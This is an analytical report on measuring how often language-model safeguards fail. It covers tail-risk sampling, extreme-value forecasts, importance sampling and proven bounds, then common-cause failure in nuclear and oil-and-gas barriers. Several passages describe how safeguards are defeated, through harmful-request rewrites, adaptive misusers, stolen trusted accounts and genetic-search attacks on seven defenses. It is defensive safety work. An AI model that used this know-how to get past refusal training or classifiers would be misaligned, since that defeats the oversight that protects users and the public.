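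In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sending a model the same harmful request many times. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public test set to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Another language model, trained as a judge, scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

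| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count in the last column, so the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that the model usually helped. The column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged two harmless answers in 100,000, the figure would be about 18 per cent even if no answer were harmful, as high as the figure for Olmo-3-7B. All five are fairly small models that anyone can download, and the figures can't be applied to current commercial services.

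### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A developer can test thousands of requests before release, but the service may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the risk at that scale from the smaller set of tests. They define three measures of risk using a request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour.

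The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the requests that a service receives. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each request gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ widely. If 10,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001 and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent. Calculating residual harm requires the expected number of harmful answers, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, which none of these measures quite gives. In a busy service, the aggregate risk soon gets close to 1 and stops being informative, while the expected number continues to rise.

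The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of requests above a given score then falls along a straight line:

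log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one request in n scores above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the last forecast would have been about 0.011, roughly a ninth as high. With only ten scores to fit, the choice of test requests can easily produce such differences.

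To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Of the forecasts from the ten highest scores, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86 per cent for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. If the 72 per cent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent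 must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a service look safer than it is. A bound with 95 per cent confidence may be too low at most one time in 20, so these forecasts are estimates rather than bounds. A developer could multiply them by a safety margin, but choosing the margin would require knowing how large the underestimates can get, and Jones and colleagues leave measures of uncertainty to later work.

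An estimator that tends to overestimate may still be the right choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models, estimating single-token probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own less biased method usually did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Some methods returned an estimate of exactly zero because they found no input that triggered the event, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

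Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer for each substance. This takes little compute because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. But the calculation leaves out every other answer that would help just as much. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability rose from below 0.5 in the test set to above 0.5 in the larger set.

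The experiments extend the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would have to extend it by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, although checking it would require generating millions or billions of requests. The main danger is a rare group of requests unlike the rest. If one request in a million is in a language in which the model seldom refuses, probably none of the ten highest scores among 1,000 requests will come from a request in that language.

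### Samples from a less safe model

Drawing enough answers to measure a small probability is expensive. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 answers will contain one on average and none at all about 37 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

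estimated probability = (1/k) Σ J(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ), summed over k answers.

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and r(x) is the probability that the copy gives it. J(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original and 0.5 in the copy. In 1,000 answers from the copy, it appears about 500 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001, which is correct. The original would probably not have produced the answer at all in 1,000 attempts.

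Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 answers by the copy with those from 10,000 answers by the original. The estimates mostly agreed, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also applied it to flattery and invented facts, where it reduced the number of answers needed most when the behaviour was rarest.

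This comparison can't confirm the very small estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. Even for a request that gave ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues left out requests that gave no harmful answers in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many runs. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the copy rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often. Suppose that the original in the example can also give a second harmful answer with probability 0.0003, which raises the true risk to 0.0004, but the copy gives it only once in a million answers. In about 999 runs out of 1,000, the copy will not produce the second answer, and the estimate will still be about 0.0001. In the remaining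 run, the estimate will be about 0.3. These estimates average out to the correct value, but a developer who makes one run will almost certainly get about a quarter of the true risk, with no sign that anything is missing. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing a copy that stays close to the original, but they cannot rule it out.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, looked more closely at such errors. They estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Like Angell and colleagues, they made the rare answers more common and corrected for this afterwards. This let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with the same number of generated tokens. They also calculated a 96 per cent confidence interval for each estimate. Some of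 the smallest estimates changed by nearly their whole value between runs of half length and full length, and they conclude that these estimates are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

Their analysis used about a billion tokens. Google's Gemini models process that many in a few seconds, based on the monthly total that Dorman and colleagues quote, so a large developer could run a similar analysis for a request of special interest. But most of the analysis concerned a single opening line, and a developer would have to cover many thousands of requests.

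### The effect of wording

The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each. It declined to rewrite the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewrites were not meant to get past safeguards and generally kept the meaning of the originals, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite.

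The worst of 25 estimates may be high partly by chance, so Angell and colleagues checked by drawing answers directly from the original models. They drew 100 answers to each request in a subset of 100. For Phi-4, 5 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer with the original wording, and 31 per cent did with the worst rewrite. The figures were 11 and 61 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 17 and 64 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

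A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use to a developer who needs q. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for each request, but not the number of requests. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and each of the others does so once in a million times. The average is about 0.0001, nearly all of it from the one bad wording. A developer who tests 1,000 wordings has a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad wording. Even with a perfect estimate for every wording tested, the developer would then report one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

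To predict the risk from new requests, Angell and colleagues use the share, s, of tested requests whose probability is at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests will be above the threshold is then 1 − sⁿ. They estimated s from a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewrites and predicted the results for the other 70 per cent well.

This was an easier test than a real service would be. Because the division was random, rewrites of the same original request probably ended up in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The formula also fails when no tested request is above the threshold, because it then estimates s as 1 and predicts zero risk for any number of new requests. If about 2,300 requests were tested and none was above the threshold, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that at most 0.13 per cent of requests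 are above it. If the share were that high, the chance that at least one of the 5,400 new requests is above the threshold would be 99.9 per cent.

### Proven limits on the chance of harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a limit that is certain for a given request, model and set of sampling settings. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. An oracle checks each partial answer for harm, and one found harmful counts as harmful however it continues.

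The tree is far too large to search completely, but every harmful branch adds to the total risk. If a search finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.0000003 and 0.0000001, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.0000004, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search towards branches that look likely to become harmful. The result is still a valid lower bound if the guidance is poor, though it may be less useful.

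The result is a lower bound, which can refute a safety claim but can't support one. If a developer claimed that the chance of a harmful answer to this request was below one in ten million, the two branches would prove the claim wrong. A very small lower bound could mean that the model is safe, or that it is unsafe and the search failed to find its harmful answers.

A lower bound for one wording may also imply little about a whole service. If one harmful request in 1,000 has the wording that Nazeri and colleagues tested, a lower bound of 0.0000004 for that wording proves only that q is at least 0.0000000004. They leave the extension from single requests to a distribution of requests for later work.

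The search generated 1,000 tokens in total for each combination of request, model and settings. Its lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer were at most about one in a million, and many were far smaller. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens usually found nothing harmful, so it gave a lower bound of zero. But in a few cases where harmful answers were common, ordinary sampling was much more informative. In one, it supported a lower bound of 0.024, whereas the search proved only about 0.000000004.

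Nazeri and colleagues take their upper bounds only from the Clopper-Pearson interval for ordinary sampling, which holds with 95 per cent confidence and is not a proof. These bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. They are so high because 1,000 tokens yield only a few answers, about 11 for the highest bound. In a typical example, the proven lower bound was 0.0000004 and the upper bound was 0.052, more than 100,000 times as high. More sampling would reduce the upper bound, but only at the usual rate of 3/n, where n is the number of sampled answers.

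A proven upper bound is possible in principle. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that calculates proven lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one request has a specified property. To prove that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, such a program would have to show that answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999 per cent are harmless. This may be feasible when a few short answers account for nearly all the probability. But an answer of 100 tokens with just two equally likely choices at each step has about 10³⁰ possible versions, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. *BEAVER* describes its tolerance as a probability above which it resolves every sequence, so almost any practical tolerance would leave all the complete answers in this example unresolved.

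The meaning of a proof also depends on the oracle, which decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains a word from a short list. One such answer lists the finished substance as one of its own ingredients, so it is doubtful that the answer would help someone trying to cause harm. The lower bound is correct for answers that contain a listed word, but it may not hold for answers that give useful help.

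### From the model's answers to the service

A developer can use the forecasts and the reweighted samples to estimate how often a judge program would label the model's answers as harmful, for requests from a fixed distribution. To estimate q for a real service, the developer also has to account for the judge's errors, users who change their approach, and the other safeguards.

If the judge misses half of the harmful answers at random, the estimate is half what it should be, which is a small error compared with the others. As with a clean test run, the greater danger is a kind of help that the judge never detects. The estimate can also leave out partial help. With Angell and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, an answer that scores 0.5 counts as harmless, but it may still be residual assistance, which belongs in the sum under h2, the chance of harm even when the barriers worked.

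The requests in these experiments did not depend on the model's earlier answers, whereas an adaptive adversary's would. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such adversaries or other differences between test requests and real ones. Their worst-query risk for 10,000 requests describes what someone might find by trying 10,000 requests at random. A person who learns from each answer may need far fewer, and the fitted line does not give that number. Angell and colleagues considered only single exchanges and left longer conversations and models that reason before answering for later work.

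Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could also track the highest elicitation probability while the service is running and update the forecast. This would help if users' habits changed gradually, but it would give less warning of a new way around the safeguards, which could raise the probability from nearly zero to nearly one between two updates.

The experiments tested models without the classifiers, account bans and identity checks of a service like the one Clymer and colleagues describe. A user who tried to send such a service the same harmful request 10,000 times would probably be banned long before finishing. The estimates therefore measure how often refusal training alone fails, and q for the whole service should be lower.

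A developer could account for an output classifier by setting J(x) to 1 only for harmful answers that the classifier lets through. The importance sampling formula would otherwise stay the same. Measuring the classifier separately and multiplying the two results would be less safe, because wording that gets past the model's training may also get past the classifier, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples.

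## Common-cause failures in engineered protection

The plant example multiplied the failure probabilities of its two barriers, which is correct only if they fail independently. Real barriers often share something that makes them likely to fail together, such as a design, a power supply or a maintenance crew. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more barriers fail because of one shared cause. In a system with several good barriers, such failures can easily outnumber those in which the barriers fail independently at the same time.

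### Causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure needs a root cause, the basic reason a component fails, and a coupling factor, a feature that exposes several components to the same cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for both at six Norwegian oil and gas installations. In one case, 11 shutdown valves failed to close because they were a type that opens when it loses power, and the installation needed a type that closes. The root cause was the wrong choice of valve, and the coupling factor was that the same choice applied to all 11. A second valve of the same type behind each one would have failed too.

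Testing can also miss a common cause of failure. At one installation, all the emergency valves on the pipes from the sea floor closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure, although they had to close at both. Their gaskets had oxidised and their springs had creased. Repeated tests at normal pressure would not have revealed the fault.

Engineers can remove the root cause, for example by fitting filters that keep sand from wearing out the valves. They can also weaken the coupling by separating components or by using diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. However, technicians who maintain diverse equipment become less familiar with each kind and may make more mistakes.

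### The beta factor and the alpha factors

The simplest calculation uses one number, β (beta), the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause shared with the other barriers. If two barriers each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Here βp is the contribution of shared causes, and the squared term is that of coincidences. If p is 0.01 and β is 5 per cent, shared causes contribute 0.0005 and coincidences 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 that independence would give. A third barrier of the same kind would remove nearly all the coincidences but leave the 0.0005, because in this model a shared cause disables every barrier. Assuming independence would give one in a million for the three barriers, which is 500 times too low.

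In practice, a shared cause often disables some components and spares the rest. The alpha-factor model allows for this. As Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, explain, each alpha factor is the share of failure events that involve a given number of components. In a group of four, α₂ is the share of events in which exactly two fail. If each component has a pfd of p, the chance that a shared cause disables all four on a demand is

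4α₄p / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + 4α₄).

The multipliers are needed because an event that disables four components counts as four component failures.

Analysts seldom have enough data to measure all the alpha factors. In an example from Troffaes and colleagues, 35 failure events disabled one component, one event disabled two, and none disabled three or four. An analyst who initially expected α₄ to be 0.005 could conclude that it is about 0.001, while one whose prior favoured no particular values would conclude that it is 0.025. If each component has a pfd of 0.01, these analysts would put the chance of losing all four at 0.00004 and 0.00085 respectively. Troffaes and colleagues therefore update a set of priors and report the range of results.

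*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear analysts use the alpha-factor model in practice. The standard version treats the components in a group as interchangeable, so it does not suit a group of unlike barriers. The paper also explains how a known failure changes the estimate for the remaining components. In the example with two barriers and a β of 5 per cent, each barrier normally fails on one demand in 100. Once operators discover that one has failed from an unknown cause, the chance that the other will also fail rises to about 6 in 100. If they then test the other barrier and it works, they can rule out a shared cause and return to the lower figure.

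### Measured beta factors

Companies in the oil and gas industry had mostly taken their beta factors from expert judgement and nuclear data. To get figures from experience, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports with staff from the six installations. They counted dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. They classed failures as shared if components of the same type failed from the same cause at about the same time.

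| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Of these, shared | β assumed before | β suggested by Hauge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

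If two barriers each have a pfd of 0.01, their joint failure probability is about 0.0013 with a β of 12 per cent and about 0.0021 with a β of 20 per cent. An engineer who assumed a β of 5 per cent would underestimate these probabilities by factors of about 2.2 and 3.5.

The suggested values also involve judgement. Of the 54 failures among liquid-level transmitters, 13 came from three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Treating each event as disabling only two transmitters gives 13 per cent, and a method that allows for the size of the group gives 18 per cent. For fire dampers, the same three methods gave 36 to 52 per cent, but Hauge and colleagues considered these values too high for general use and suggested 20 per cent. More than half of the shared damper failures came from six dampers on one air inlet, which failed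 a test together and again two years later, and nobody investigated the cause further.

For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5 to 40 per cent across installations, so the average could be far too low for a particular plant. It could also be too high, because Hauge and colleagues counted components that failed together even if they did not back each other up.

### Programs by separate teams

Copies of one program have the same faults, so an input that defeats one copy defeats them all. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) applies the beta-factor method to software in a reactor shutdown system with four parallel divisions. For one type of processor, it estimates a probability of 0.000155 for an individual failure and 0.0000085 for a failure in all four divisions at once. These are rough estimates, based on the likelihood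 of human error during development and intended for use when there is little test data. By these estimates, about 5 per cent of the failures affect every division. If the divisions ran identical software on nearly identical inputs, the true share could be much higher.

Designers can instead ask separate teams to write programs for the same task, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about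 ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent.

Separate versions can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Knight and Leveson's work shows considerable benefits on average. They add that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently without critical failure where designers used diversity.

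Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation for joint failures in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so teams that never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

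P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence would give the squared average. In this model the true figure is never lower, because a variance cannot be negative, and it equals the squared average only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs have a difficulty (the chance that a program fails on them) of 0.001 and the other 10 per cent have a difficulty of 0.1. The average is 0.0109, so if the failures of two programs were unrelated, both would fail on about 0.00012 of inputs. The actual chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.001, which is 8.4 times as high. When one program fails, the input is about 92 per cent likely to be a hard one, so the other program fails about 9 per cent of the time, compared with its average of about 1 per cent.

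Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two teams to use different methods, so that an input might be hard for one team and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two difficulties rise and fall together:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Covariance can be negative. Suppose that each team again finds 10 per cent of inputs hard, with the same difficulties as before, but no input is hard for both. The chance of joint failure is then about 0.00002, less than a fifth of what it would be if the teams failed independently. Designers who want diversity should therefore look for methods with different weaknesses, and keeping the teams apart may not be enough.

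Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that both models describe the average behavior of randomly chosen pairs of programs. A safety case usually concerns one particular pair. Applying the formula to that pair requires knowing which inputs make each program fail, and an engineer who knew that would normally fix the programs.

### A ceiling on the credit for redundancy

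Two barriers cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, however dependent their failures are. If each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01, the probability that both fail is at most 0.01, which is the same bound the operator would have with only one barrier.

In the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, revised in 2020, ONR advises that claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. If a system has two parts, each with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, independence would give one failure in a million demands, but the operator would normally claim no better than one in 100,000. ONR judges this to be the best limit that current data and methods can reasonably support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may have to use one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR would consider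 a better figure in exceptional circumstances, if operators had accumulated enough good data.

The ceiling limits what an operator may claim, but it doesn't show that the true figure is below it. If two barriers each have a pfd of 0.01, an operator who assumes they are independent would claim one in 10,000. That claim is well within the ceiling, but a β of 5 per cent makes the true figure six times as high. ONR therefore also expects operators to substantiate whatever common-cause figure they use.

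If the ceiling on claimed reliability leaves a safety function short of what is required, ONR asks for at least two independent safety measures, taking account of diversity and physical separation. The operator then has to show that the measures are independent, which raises the original problem again, this time between whole safety measures.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter proposal for digital safety systems from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry body. Under it, analysts assume that a software fault disables the whole system, with probability 1, and calculate how much the risk to the plant increases. In the sum for residual harm, this means setting q, the chance that the barriers fail on a demand, to 1. This avoids any argument about β, but Bao and colleagues object that it can hide the safety benefits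 of good digital systems.

### A channel that may be perfect

The software-based protection system at Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its hardwired backup is much simpler and may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed a bound for pairs like this, in which either of two channels can make the plant safe.

Channel A is complex and has a pfd of p_A. Channel B is simple, and p_B is the chance that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the bound assumes the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

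P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The two numbers can be multiplied because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand. When A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which would make another fallible channel more likely to fail as well. Multiplying the two channels' pfds would ignore this effect, which Eckhardt and Lee described.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the bound is one in 100,000, averaged over the uncertainty about B. In a plant that faces 10,000 demands, there is a 99 per cent chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect and the system could fail about ten times.

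"Perfect" here means only that B never fails in the way that matters for safety. A program can match its written specification exactly and still be imperfect if the specification is wrong. Engineers could have made the same mistake in both channels, or connected both to the same faulty sensor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both, and assume that such a fault makes the system certain to fail:

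P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

The capital letters stand for the assessor's probabilities, since nobody knows the true values. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for C, based on the limits that British assessors place on reliability claims. With the values above, the total is about two in 100,000. If both channels improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

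An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why C matters. Two engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the aircraft's two fuel computers, the one in control could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby call this essentially a common-cause failure and trace it to a mistake about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

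Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also object, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, that the product bound does not settle how an assessor's doubts about the two channels are related. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be good or poor. P_A and P_B would be 0.0001 and 0.001 with good developers, and 0.0019 and 0.019 with poor ones. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00001, but the average of the products is 0.000018.

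Littlewood and Rushby argue that only concerns common to both channels should link beliefs about p_A and p_B, and that a generous value for C covers these concerns. They also describe Littlewood and Povyakalo's alternative, which does not require the beliefs to be independent. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million. This is a bound, but it leaves up to 15 per cent doubt, which is a lot for a claim about a reactor.

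The hardest part may be finding a believable value for P_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for software that engineers have thoroughly tested and analysed, perhaps with a mathematical proof, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. If testing reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers must replace the whole channel.

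*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers evidence from similar earlier systems. Ten perfect predecessors would leave a one-in-12 chance that the next system was imperfect, by the reasoning Littlewood and Strigini applied to ten successful projects. If the next system backs up a channel with a pfd of 0.001, the bound is about 0.00008 before adding C. As before, the assessor would have to know that the earlier systems were perfect.

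### Conditions for a language-model service

The safeguards of a language-model service have several possible coupling factors. A developer may build the classifiers from the same base model as the assistant, train them on the same examples, or give every safeguard the same definition of harm. Misusers also look for the requests that are hardest for the safeguards. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of inputs had a difficulty of 0.1. If misusers learned to send only those inputs, both safeguards would fail on 1 in 100 of their requests, which is 84 times the rate expected for the original mix if the safeguards failed independently.

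Applying a ceiling like ONR's to language models would require evidence of how often their safeguards fail together, like the evidence Hauge and colleagues collected for valves. The figure would also have to hold for requests that attackers choose. ONR's reasoning would lead to a weak ceiling, because it takes account of complexity, novelty and the nature of the threat. Separate ONR guidance calls computer-based safety systems inherently complex and unsuited to traditional reliability assessment. A ceiling of one failure per 1,000 harmful requests would still allow ten failures a year in a service that receives 10,000 such requests a year. Even one per 100,000 would allow 10,000 failures a year if the service received a billion.

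The possibly perfect channel must be a safeguard with an exactly defined task and a design simple enough to verify. It must also be able to stop every request that the other safeguards might miss. Refusal training and classifiers do not qualify, because testers already know of requests that defeat them. For these safeguards p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than the pfd of the other channel.

The safeguard must also leave the service usable. A filter that blocked every answer would be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, just as a reactor that never started would never need an emergency shutdown. They count unnecessary shutdowns as a separate kind of failure with its own consequences, and a developer would have to treat refusals of harmless requests the same way.

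A simple access rule comes closer. Suppose a developer removes a dangerous capability from the public model and offers it only through a separate model, guarded by a small program that admits only approved accounts. Engineers might be able to verify that program. If it were perfect, no wording of a request could get an unapproved user through, even one who always defeated the other safeguards. For such an attacker, p_A equals 1 and the bound becomes C + P_B, which limits the chance that the attacker succeeds at all.

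But the program would be perfect only at checking whether an account was approved. An approved user might misuse the model, someone might steal an approved account, or the public model might have kept more of the capability than the developer believed. The bound would cover these cases only if the developer included them in C, and verifying the program would provide no evidence about how likely they are.

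## Whether language-model safeguards fail together

A language model's safeguards can fail on the same requests because they share several dependencies, the most obvious being the model itself. Refusal training works only if the model recognises a harmful request. A probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm, relies on the same recognition. If a user makes a harmful request in a language that the model handles poorly, the model may fail to refuse and the probe may detect nothing.

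Safeguards can also share training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what AI systems have in common when they write, defend and test the same software. Models from different companies may have been trained on overlapping public data or derived from the same earlier model, so a classifier from another company may still make the same mistakes. Ghanem also lists shared tools, shared settings and the specification used in every check.

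In a language-model service, the specification is the developer's definition of harm. If that definition omits a dangerous kind of help, every safeguard will let it through.

An operator (a company that builds its own product on the service) might also disable several safeguards with one setting. For example, if it exempts trusted accounts from both the input and output classifiers, someone who steals one of those accounts can misuse the model without being checked by either classifier.

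Finally, the safeguards face the same misusers, who can search for a request that gets past all of them.

### The correlation between two safeguards

Suppose that two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and that ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. The share that both miss is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This follows from the definition of a correlation and requires no assumption about why the safeguards fail. ρ is 0 if their failures are unrelated, which leaves only the product, and 1 if they miss equal shares and always fail together.

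For example, if each safeguard misses one request in ten and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.4, both miss 4.6 per cent of requests (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046). If their misses were independent, both would miss 1 per cent. A request that gets past one safeguard therefore has a 46 per cent chance of getting past the other, rather than 10 per cent.

A given correlation matters more when the safeguards are better. If each misses one request in 100 and ρ is still 0.4, about 0.4 per cent of requests get past both, which is 41 times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. At such low failure rates, ρ has nearly the same effect as the beta factor that engineers use for common-cause failures.

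### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards, using two freely downloadable models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They ran an automated genetic search three times against each safeguard to try to get harmful answers to 100 harmful tasks. Another language model graded the answers.

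Three quantities are easy to confuse: whether two safeguards fail on the same tasks when someone attacks them separately, whether they fail on the same prompt, and how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards installed together. The third is the q that a safety case needs.

The table shows how often the attacks on Vicuna succeeded against each safeguard alone. The last column is for a different attack, directed by a language model.

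| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Search by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | reads the model's activity in an early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
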